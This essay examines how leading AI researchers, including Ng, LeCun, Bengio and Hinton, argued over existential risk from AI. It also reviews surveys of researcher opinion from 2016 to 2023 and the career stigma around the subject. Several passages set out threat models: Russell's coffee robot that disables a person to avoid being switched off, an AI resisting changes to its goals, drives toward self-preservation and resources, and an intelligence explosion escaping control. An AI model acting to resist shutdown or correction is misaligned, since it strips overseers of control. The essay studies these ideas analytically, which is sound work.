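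Ng would presumably call 10% far too high, but his argument doesn't depend on a lower figure, because he rejects the assumption that a year of research is worth the same whenever it is done. Suppose useful work can begin only when machines resembling general AI exist, say in year 20. Then researchers who start now will waste their first 20 years. By year 25 they will have done five of the 20 useful years of work they need, the same as researchers who waited until year 20 to start.

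In August 2015, GiveWell published some candidate research problems on AI risk, suggested by two machine learning researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. They proposed work on programs that learn what people value, without anyone having to write it down, and on systems that estimate more accurately how likely they are to be wrong. Researchers could try both on the systems they already had. That answers Ng's remark that he didn't know how to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that the results would carry over to far more capable machines. Muehlhauser himself acknowledged, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, that the technical challenge might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research.

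### No known path to general AI

Ng also told Fusion that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He cited English-Chinese translation systems, which had processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn very differently. In the Quora answer, he added that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the limited supply of labels held it back.

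Yoshua Bengio reasoned similarly. According to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years". By 2022 he was close to changing his mind. In MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he said that the results looked magical to the naked eye and that people underestimated how much science remained to be done. People had to label huge numbers of pictures to teach a car to recognise pedestrians, and no animal learns like that. "We're missing something big," he said. He also argued against the idea of a machine that rapidly improves itself, because learning systems improve themselves slowly, from millions of examples, and only at specialised tasks.

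Yann LeCun also thought human-level AI was far off, but he had no doubt it would come. When Piatetsky (2014) asked him about the singularity in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, he said, "We will have intelligent machines. It's clearly a matter of time." Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that he expected human-level machines to take decades. LeCun also told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that progress that looks exponential usually hits a physical, economic or social limit and levels off.

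Geoffrey Hinton agreed with the sceptics only about timing. In a November 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, he expected general AI no sooner than 2070. But when the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and admitted to Bostrom that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By then Hinton had already accepted the most contested step in the argument for AI risk, eight years before he became famous for warning about it.

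People who worried about AI risk mostly granted that nobody knew the path to advanced AI. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he agreed "whole-heartedly" and that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. But they denied that this ignorance justifies confidence that advanced AI is far off. Ng's Quora answer is open to this objection, since he says there that nobody can predict when the next breakthrough will come, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of hundreds of years. Muehlhauser wanted people to distrust confident predictions of both early and late dates. Russell's favourite illustration, Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, shows that an expert can be proved wrong overnight, but one example doesn't show how often that happens.

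The lack of a known path to general AI also lends some support to Ng's argument about early work. If general AI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, safety techniques designed for today's systems may not work on it.

### The intelligence explosion

Much of the case for urgent work on AI risk depended on a fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If machines improve gradually, people can correct faults as they appear. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in an essay for Edge.org's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, similarly asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, according to a column in Scientific American. DeepMind, a Google company, was studying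 how to build such an off switch, so it evidently did not consider the problem trivial. GiveWell answered the general argument by saying that a system that learns from experience and runs much faster than a brain may change too quickly for trial and error. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they know its properties and the limited range of conditions it will face, but they would have neither kind of knowledge about an agent that acts in every sort of situation.

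Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning professor at Oregon State University who had sat on the AAAI panel, criticised the explosion metaphor. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), he mocked the idea that researchers work with "Smartonium" which explodes if enough of it comes together. He thought a runaway process would need machines that run experiments, find new structure in the results, design better machines, and then give those machines the autonomy and resources to do it all again, and that people could prevent the explosion by controlling the last step.

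François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the popular deep learning library Keras, went further in a November 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He first argued that no intelligence is general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that a mind can be good at some problems only by being bad at others, and that the human brain is specialised for human life. Chollet also argued that people's abilities depend on a body, an upbringing and a culture full of tools as well as a brain, and that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have exceptional achievements. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon meet other limits. He added that no human being has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that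 if it happens, civilisation as a whole will do it, slowly.

Chollet's best evidence came from science, which already improves itself because discoveries produce instruments and methods that help with further discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had been roughly linear, because easy discoveries come first and large fields are hard to coordinate. He expected self-improving AI to face the same obstacles.

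Eliezer Yudkowsky replied within days that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds with no pattern, so it has little bearing on the real one. He noted that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while people build both and have also gone to the Moon. Russell later answered a related argument by the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that intelligence has so many dimensions that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell observed in *Human Compatible*, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell called "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. GiveWell added that evolution had little time to improve on the brains of humanity's immediate ancestors, yet the changes turned a mammal of limited importance into one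 that dominates the planet.

The comparison with science is harder to answer. One reply is that scientists have always had the same kind of brain, whereas in an intelligence explosion the brains themselves would improve. Better brains would remove one bottleneck but leave others, such as the time experiments take. Even if Chollet was right, he showed only that the change would be gradual, and a machine that takes thirty years to surpass people can still have the wrong goal.

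### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In 2015, Marginal Revolution quoted Oren Etzioni as saying that the dystopian vision of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later surveyed his colleagues about superintelligence, thought the fear depended on a smart computer creating its own goals. Alexander replied that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that this was "exactly the problem". Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps the goal that people gave it rather than creating its own.

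LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favored those drives in their ancestors. AI has no such instinct, they wrote, because it did not evolve, and intelligence supplies only the means to a goal. They added that even among people, the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker had already complained in 2014 that dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

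The argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate is a sound answer to Musk's comparison of AI to a demon. Muehlhauser accepted it and welcomed Pinker as a supporter of the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence brings no goals of its own, it does not make a system kind either. But Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that the danger comes from the usefulness of resources and continued operation for almost any goal, so their case did not depend on a drive to dominate.

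Russell used a simple decision problem to argue that a robot could have reason to disable a person even without a survival instinct, in a public Facebook exchange with LeCun and Zador in October 2019. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of getting the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is greater than zero.

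LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build that robot. Designers would put safeguards into the objective, much as societies write laws to restrain people and companies, and would correct mistakes as they found them. This works in the toy problem if pressing the button carries a penalty *c*. The robot then presses only when *c* is smaller than *p*, and since *p* cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 1 always stops it. Russell was worried about the real world, where the designers would have to foresee every harmful shortcut and a more capable machine would find more of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice each omission in time to repair it, which again depends partly on how fast the machines improve.

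LeCun and Zador's reasoning also depends on the assumption that AI will not evolve. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

### The Edge.org discussion

Pinker and Kelly made their 2014 comments in a discussion of *Superintelligence* on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. The discussion began with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the fear of AI distracts from the machinery that does the damage. He imagined cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an algorithm sent the drones, so society should control the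 drones and forget about the algorithm. Muehlhauser replied that this was like crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its hands. Kelly doubted that an AI would gain anything by making itself unalterable. The standard answer is that an AI has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because after a change it would no longer pursue its present ones. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the whole case rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, but neither MIRI nor Bostrom made that argument.

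GiveWell's staff wrote to senior computer scientists and attended the Puerto Rico conference, hoping to find sophisticated arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for. In August 2015 GiveWell judged the Edge arguments "largely unconvincing" and agreed with Russell's complaint about them.

GiveWell's verdict is fair to the Edge contributors but is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers. Of the 18 people who replied to Lanier, only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had made their careers in AI research. Ng, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton took no part. GiveWell was also not neutral, as it already leaned towards preparing for the risk and had just hired Muehlhauser, a connection it disclosed. Still, a reader who was actively searching in mid-2015 could not find a careful published rebuttal by a leading machine learning researcher. Dietterich's short essay was about the closest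 thing to one. The field's leaders mostly commented in interviews, when asked about Musk.

### Hype and funding

LeCun's complaint about hype is older than the public argument over AI risk. In a 2013 Google+ post, he wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver. He added that this had happened to neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. Integral Options' *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014) reproduces an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus that quotes the post. LeCun was attacking people who oversold their own products. In an IEEE Spectrum interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he was just as annoyed by journalists who wrote that deep learning works "just like the brain".

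Applying this to warnings about AI risk takes a further step, because someone who warns about superintelligence promises investors nothing. But they do tell the public that machines may become enormously capable, and the public may still feel cheated if that doesn't happen. Lanier took roughly this step when he blamed the mythology of AI for the periodic collapses that "hurt a lot of careers", and he said the criticism was widely shared.

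The concern that one person's talk of extinction could cost everyone funding has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If it is, protecting the field's grants is a poor reason to keep quiet about it. The feared backlash also did not come, and investment in AI kept growing after the warnings of 2014 and 2015. But the concern is relevant to the stigma because it gives researchers a motive to disapprove of colleagues who raise the subject, whatever they privately think of its merits.

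### Present harms

Ng thought job losses were the bigger worry. In the Quora answer he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom", and by 2017 he was saying that people used the hype to "whitewash" the damage to employment. He proposed remedies such as a basic income or paying unemployed people to study. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he worried less about computers taking over than about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. Lanier cited translators, who get nothing for supplying the examples that translation software needs, because people mistake the software for an independent mind.

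Others made the same complaint, citing discrimination. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that the people speaking loudest about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might well be the greatest threat, while biased software was already harming other people. The argument was still being made in 2023, when Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* used the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have.

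In 2015 there was little sign that concern about AI risk was taking resources away from other problems. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and Ng named no programme for displaced workers that had lost money to them. Half of FLI's research document was about near-term problems. The distraction argument is stronger as a criticism of the safety researchers' own priorities. GiveWell noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, although these dangers might matter as much as losing control of AI. Amodei thought that AI's effect on relations between states might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

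### Who counts as an expert

Ramez Naam pointed out that none of Musk, Hawking and Gates was an AI researcher, which is a fair reason to give their opinions less weight. LeCun made a similar argument against Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the singularity, saying that he had never written a paper that taught anyone how to make progress in AI. Kurzweil, however, was an optimist. The argument did not work against Russell, Legg or Schmidhuber, who were AI researchers. Popular Science instead called the worried researchers an "extreme minority", without counting them.

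Muehlhauser gave a better reply. He pointed out that knowing how to build search engines and driverless cars does not make AI scientists good at long-range forecasting, and that their record of predicting progress in AI was mixed. Someone who has built many learning systems probably has better intuitions about how quickly the next ones will improve, but it is less clear that this experience helps predict what a much more capable system would do with a badly chosen goal.

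In the comments under Alexander's list of worried researchers, a reader argued that people who are optimistic about general AI are more likely to go into the field, so it was no surprise that some insiders believed in superintelligence. Alexander answered that this argument was fine as long as the people making it did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because "otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

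### What the sceptics conceded

When pressed a little, most of the leading sceptics agreed that somebody should be thinking about the problem. LeCun called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but when an interviewer asked him to clarify, he recommended precautionary measures, guidelines and AI ethics panels, modelled on the bioethics panels that preceded the wide use of genetic engineering. He added that there was "quite a bit of time". According to a LessWrong commenter's summary of one of his talks, he favoured discussion over action because he thought there was some risk, but less than the public believed.

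Eric Horvitz of Microsoft doubted that the programs of the day could grow into something that would take over the world. But he told National Public Radio that even if the chance was small, the stakes were high enough to justify "time and effort to be proactive". He and other AI scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. When asked whether it was still important to think about AI's eventual consequences, Bengio said "Absolutely". Ng conceded the least, telling the San Francisco conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but would not want to sit on one.

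Horvitz made the same insurance argument as FLI's research document. But LeCun's panels could meet a few times a year, and endorsing them gave researchers no reason to move any students onto the control problem, which Russell wanted at the centre of the field.

### Argument and ridicule

A researcher who says that general AI needs new ideas, or that early safety work won't transfer, is disagreeing, and even widespread disagreement isn't evidence of stigma. Ridicule is different, because it lowers the standing of anyone who holds the view and gives them no argument to answer. Ng did both. He gave reasons for everything he said in his February 2015 interview, but people remembered and repeated the joke about Mars. His phrases "phantom" and "evil killer robots" described the other side's view in a form that nobody careful held. Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to religious superstition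 and called the fear a "silly way of expressing anxiety", though he also said that many believers were great people. Bengio, Horvitz and Dietterich hardly mocked anyone, and LeCun was mostly polite in these years.

The harshest language came from journalists, as when Popular Science called the obsession with superintelligence "bigger, and dumber" and joked about firewalled summoning chambers.

One LessWrong commenter at the time thought that Ng's interview would nudge AI risk back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about", at least in the public mind. The forum also has one report from inside a laboratory. In the discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory wrote in 2016 that they had talked to Bengio about AI risk several times, and that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted their position. The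 student saw "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude but doubted that it would change fast enough.

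## What surveys show researchers believed

Surveys show roughly how many researchers agreed with Ng and how many with Russell, which the rival lists of 2015 could not. Most of the machine learning researchers who answered the best survey of the decade thought, like the field's leaders, that work on AI risk could wait. But most also thought the problem was real, and the typical respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%.

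### Early polls

A 1972 survey of computer scientists included a question about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years.

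Bostrom and Vincent Müller, also a philosopher, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns of the table give each group's average probability for the two bad outcomes.

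| Group | Replies | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's headline result, in the bottom row, was a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. It is poor evidence about AI researchers in general, because 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited authors are a better guide to opinion at the top of the field. They gave 21% to the two bad outcomes and 60% to the two good ones. Their 8% for an existential catastrophe is an average of only 29 people's answers, so a few high ones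 could have raised it.

Refusals may have distorted the results further, since the invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, replied that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email. Only three responded, too few to show whether sceptics had avoided the survey.

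### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review with the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was an anonymous poll that AAAI had sent in March to 193 of its fellows, people with long and distinguished records in the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the poll's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

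Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom might well have done the same, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

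Dafoe and Russell were right that researchers who expected superintelligence to arrive late could still be concerned about it. Etzioni's longest interval also grouped fellows who expected it in 2045 with those who expected it in 2500. But the 25% who answered "never" had little reason to fear it. Dafoe and Russell's own evidence of concern was thin. They pointed to the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of whom gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome, but that could mean as few as 15 people.

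Etzioni replied in November that they still differed on many details and that time would tell. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The remark shows that at least one senior AI researcher was contemptuous of the best-known advocate of AI risk, although its target was again an outsider. Etzioni's own position was milder than his headline, and he told the website Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years or more.

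### The machine learning survey of 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, avoided the worst of these faults. In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so people who found talk of superintelligence silly had no special reason to ignore it. However, the survey's backers included the Future of Humanity Institute and FLI, which had their own views on the subject.

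One question asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents were optimistic on the whole, but at least half of them gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more.

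Another set of questions began with a passage by Russell that combined his point about variables the objective leaves out with Omohundro's point about self-preservation and resources. AI Impacts, the research project where Katja Grace and John Salvatier worked, reproduces the wording in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, 11% of respondents said that it was not a real problem and 19% that it was real but not important. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important in the field. So 70% considered the problem at least moderately important, at a time when Popular Science was calling worried researchers an "extreme minority".

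Asked next how valuable it was to work on this problem "today, compared to other problems in AI", 63% of respondents answered less or much less valuable, 28% equally valuable, and about 8% more valuable. AI Impacts summarised the survey as showing broad support for the "premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". That is too generous, because a clear majority rejected the conclusion that mattered most to safety researchers, that more people should start working on the problem now. The typical respondent's position was close to Bart Selman's, that the problem is real but needs only a few people working on it.

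Half of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely or quite likely.

Safety research in general had more support, with 48% of respondents wanting society to prioritize it more than it did and 12% wanting it prioritized less. But the survey defined it as any research meant mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, and its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research, as well as "long-term existential risks". As with the FLI letter of January 2015, researchers could support safety research without believing in AI risk.

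### What the worried had misunderstood

Grace and her colleagues also asked how much of people's concern about future AI was due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 people who answered, most thought misunderstandings explained a good deal of it, and 74 described the most important ones. The most common, in 13 answers, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven answers objected to the idea of AI ruling or fighting people, ten mentioned exaggerated ideas of what existing systems could do, and nine mentioned the gap between narrow tasks and open-ended ones. Seven blamed fiction, and five blamed poor reporting.

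Grace (2017) tried to work out whether these complaints applied to people like herself. The question was too broad to settle that, because "people's concerns" included both Russell's mathematics and journalists' stories about killer robots. She read the three most common technical complaints as one view, that AI's successes look impressive but break down when the task changes slightly, so even a machine that could live successfully as a rat is a wildly ambitious goal. She deferred to the researchers on this point and concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. But she also suspected that they had misdiagnosed the disagreement. Many AI researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades in advance, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon.

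Her suspicion fits the exchange over Etzioni's poll, in which Etzioni took a distant date as proof that there was nothing to fear. It also gives a reason for dismissal besides stigma or disagreement with Bostrom's argument. A researcher who thinks the other side has made a bad forecast will correct the forecast without considering the argument about goals.

### How firm the numbers are

The 5% figure is rough. AI Impacts found that small changes in wording greatly changed other forecasts. Respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would do all human tasks within 20 years, but others, who were first asked about particular jobs, gave a median 0.01% chance that every occupation could be automated in that time. Since their answers differed by a factor of a thousand on nearly the same event, respondents had probably not worked out the risk of extinction to within a few percentage points.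 Grace herself acknowledged that the 5% might turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities".

Respondents were also somewhat more junior than non-respondents. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field and had about 2,700 citations each, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for a sample of those who did not answer. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines. But the survey reached relatively few of the professors who hire and review, and they have more influence than their students over what is considered respectable.

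### The same questions after 2016

Three more groups of conference authors have answered versions of these questions. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors in 2019, and 524 (20%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that Grace ran the 2016 survey again in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two and is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

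| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 48% | – | 68% | 70% |

The dip in 2019 may be due to wording. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey reworded or altered many questions. In particular, it asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, a lower standard than doing every task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires as almost identical to the 2016 one.

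The median for an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023, after ChatGPT and two open letters on the dangers of AI, as it had been in 2016. Much of what changed in public over those years therefore cannot have come from a change in the typical researcher's private estimate. Opinion on priorities did change, but most of the rise came before the summer of 2022, and so before ChatGPT's release. Russell's argument also gained support. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39%, and 57% thought it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on.

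In 2022 and 2023 some respondents were also asked more directly about extinction, and the wording affected their answers. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 47% of those who got it answered 10% or more. Another version asked for the probability that a failure to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and 51% answered 10% or more. The second probability should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

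In 2023, 55% of respondents also still said that people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Many researchers evidently saw no conflict between giving extinction a chance of several per cent and thinking that most worried people were confused. Their ranking of dangers also resembled Ng's and Bengio's. Out of eleven scenarios, false information attracted the most concern, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme".

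Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with researchers' answers, which still came from the 2023 round.

### Guessing what colleagues think

None of these surveys asked researchers what they thought their colleagues believed about AI risk. The closest was a 2016 question about how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on when human-level machines would arrive. More than half answered "not much", but respondents' forecasts varied widely. Slate Star Codex noted that several were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Researchers evidently had a poor idea of what their colleagues believed, at least about timing.

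A direct test came only in 2022, after the period in question and in a neighbouring community. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The analysis covers 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

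Researchers misjudged one another badly on some subjects. They guessed that 47% of colleagues believed scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points the share who thought most published work was of dubious scientific value. Their guesses about general AI were about right. They expected a roughly even split on whether understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority, and 58% of those who took a side agreed that it should.

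This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance, at least about general AI in 2022. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. It is much weaker evidence about 2015, because language models had made general AI an ordinary topic of argument by 2022, and researchers' guesses about each other's views might have been less accurate before then. Michael and colleagues also did not define general AI and asked about its benefits along with its risks, so the 58% includes people who were simply enthusiastic.

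In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a less extreme comparison, and others objected to the idea that an AI system makes decisions at all. Kate Crawford may have been right about the affluent white men who spoke loudest on superintelligence, but in this sample agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

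### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may also have dismissed AI risk without knowing the case for it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those he invited had written NeurIPS papers, but he also emailed doctoral students, some of his own contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. The safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample.

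Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. For "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's term for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% knew at most the name. Respondents who knew "instrumental convergence" less well were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated.

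Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence for this is modest, because the correlation between familiarity and participants' answers was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Participants' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short text to read, in some cases by Russell. A clear statement of the argument should have had more effect if ignorance of it were the main obstacle, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

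The result does support Russell's complaint that critics were answering the wrong arguments. A decade after he made it, when AI risk was far better known, most of Field's respondents could still not have explained the term for one of the central arguments about it.

### What anonymous answers cannot show

Researchers can answer an anonymous questionnaire without risking their reputations, so it is a good way to find out what they privately think, but it cannot show what they would have risked saying under their own names. Measuring how much researchers held back would have required comparing individuals' private answers with their public statements, or asking them what they expected to happen if they spoke publicly, and none of these surveys did either.

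Respondents could also agree with Russell's argument without respecting the people who worked on AI risk. A reviewer could read his paragraph in 2016, tick "very important problem", and still dismiss a paper on superintelligence as science fiction. The survey had no question about whether respondents would hire someone who worked on AI risk or advise a student to take it up. It also presented Russell's argument without a rebuttal, and people tend to agree with reasonable statements put to them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

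The surveys limit how much stigma can explain. If 63% of machine learning researchers sincerely thought in 2016 that Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than others, most of the field would have left it alone even without any stigma. That view does not explain the behaviour of the 8% who thought it more valuable. If the respondents were representative, that was nearly 140 of the 1,634 authors at two conferences in a single year, and about 460 more thought it just as valuable as other work. For them, the obstacle could have been stigma, a shortage of money or, as Ng said of himself, not knowing how to work on it productively.

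## How taking up the subject could damage a career, and the evidence that it did

A machine learning researcher who agreed with Russell in 2014 could lose standing by saying so, even if nobody wished them harm. Colleagues seldom have time to examine arguments outside their specialty, so they judge the person making them instead.

### From a remark to a rejected application

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, described this reaction in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He had between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students. People were less likely to take him seriously when he introduced the subject by talking about human extinction. Those who couldn't picture how AI might cause it suspected that he wanted attention or didn't do serious research. Hobbhahn found this understandable, because he would be just as sceptical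 of someone who said that overusing fertiliser would cause human extinction.

Reasonable people can reach a harsh judgement about applicants who raise the subject, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hiring committee believes that 100 of every 1,000 applicants have poor judgement, and that 10% of those 100 talk about machines taking over the world, compared with 2% of the other 900. The committee would then expect 10 applicants with poor judgement and 18 with good judgement to raise the subject. It would put the chance that such an applicant has poor judgement at 10 in 28, or about 36%, compared with 10% for applicants in general. Most applicants who raise the subject would still have good judgement, but a committee with plenty of other good candidates does not need to take the risk.

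If 10% of the sound applicants talked about AI risk too, the committee would learn nothing from the remark and the penalty would disappear. The penalty therefore depends on how many respected people speak up, and sound researchers who keep quiet to avoid it help maintain it.

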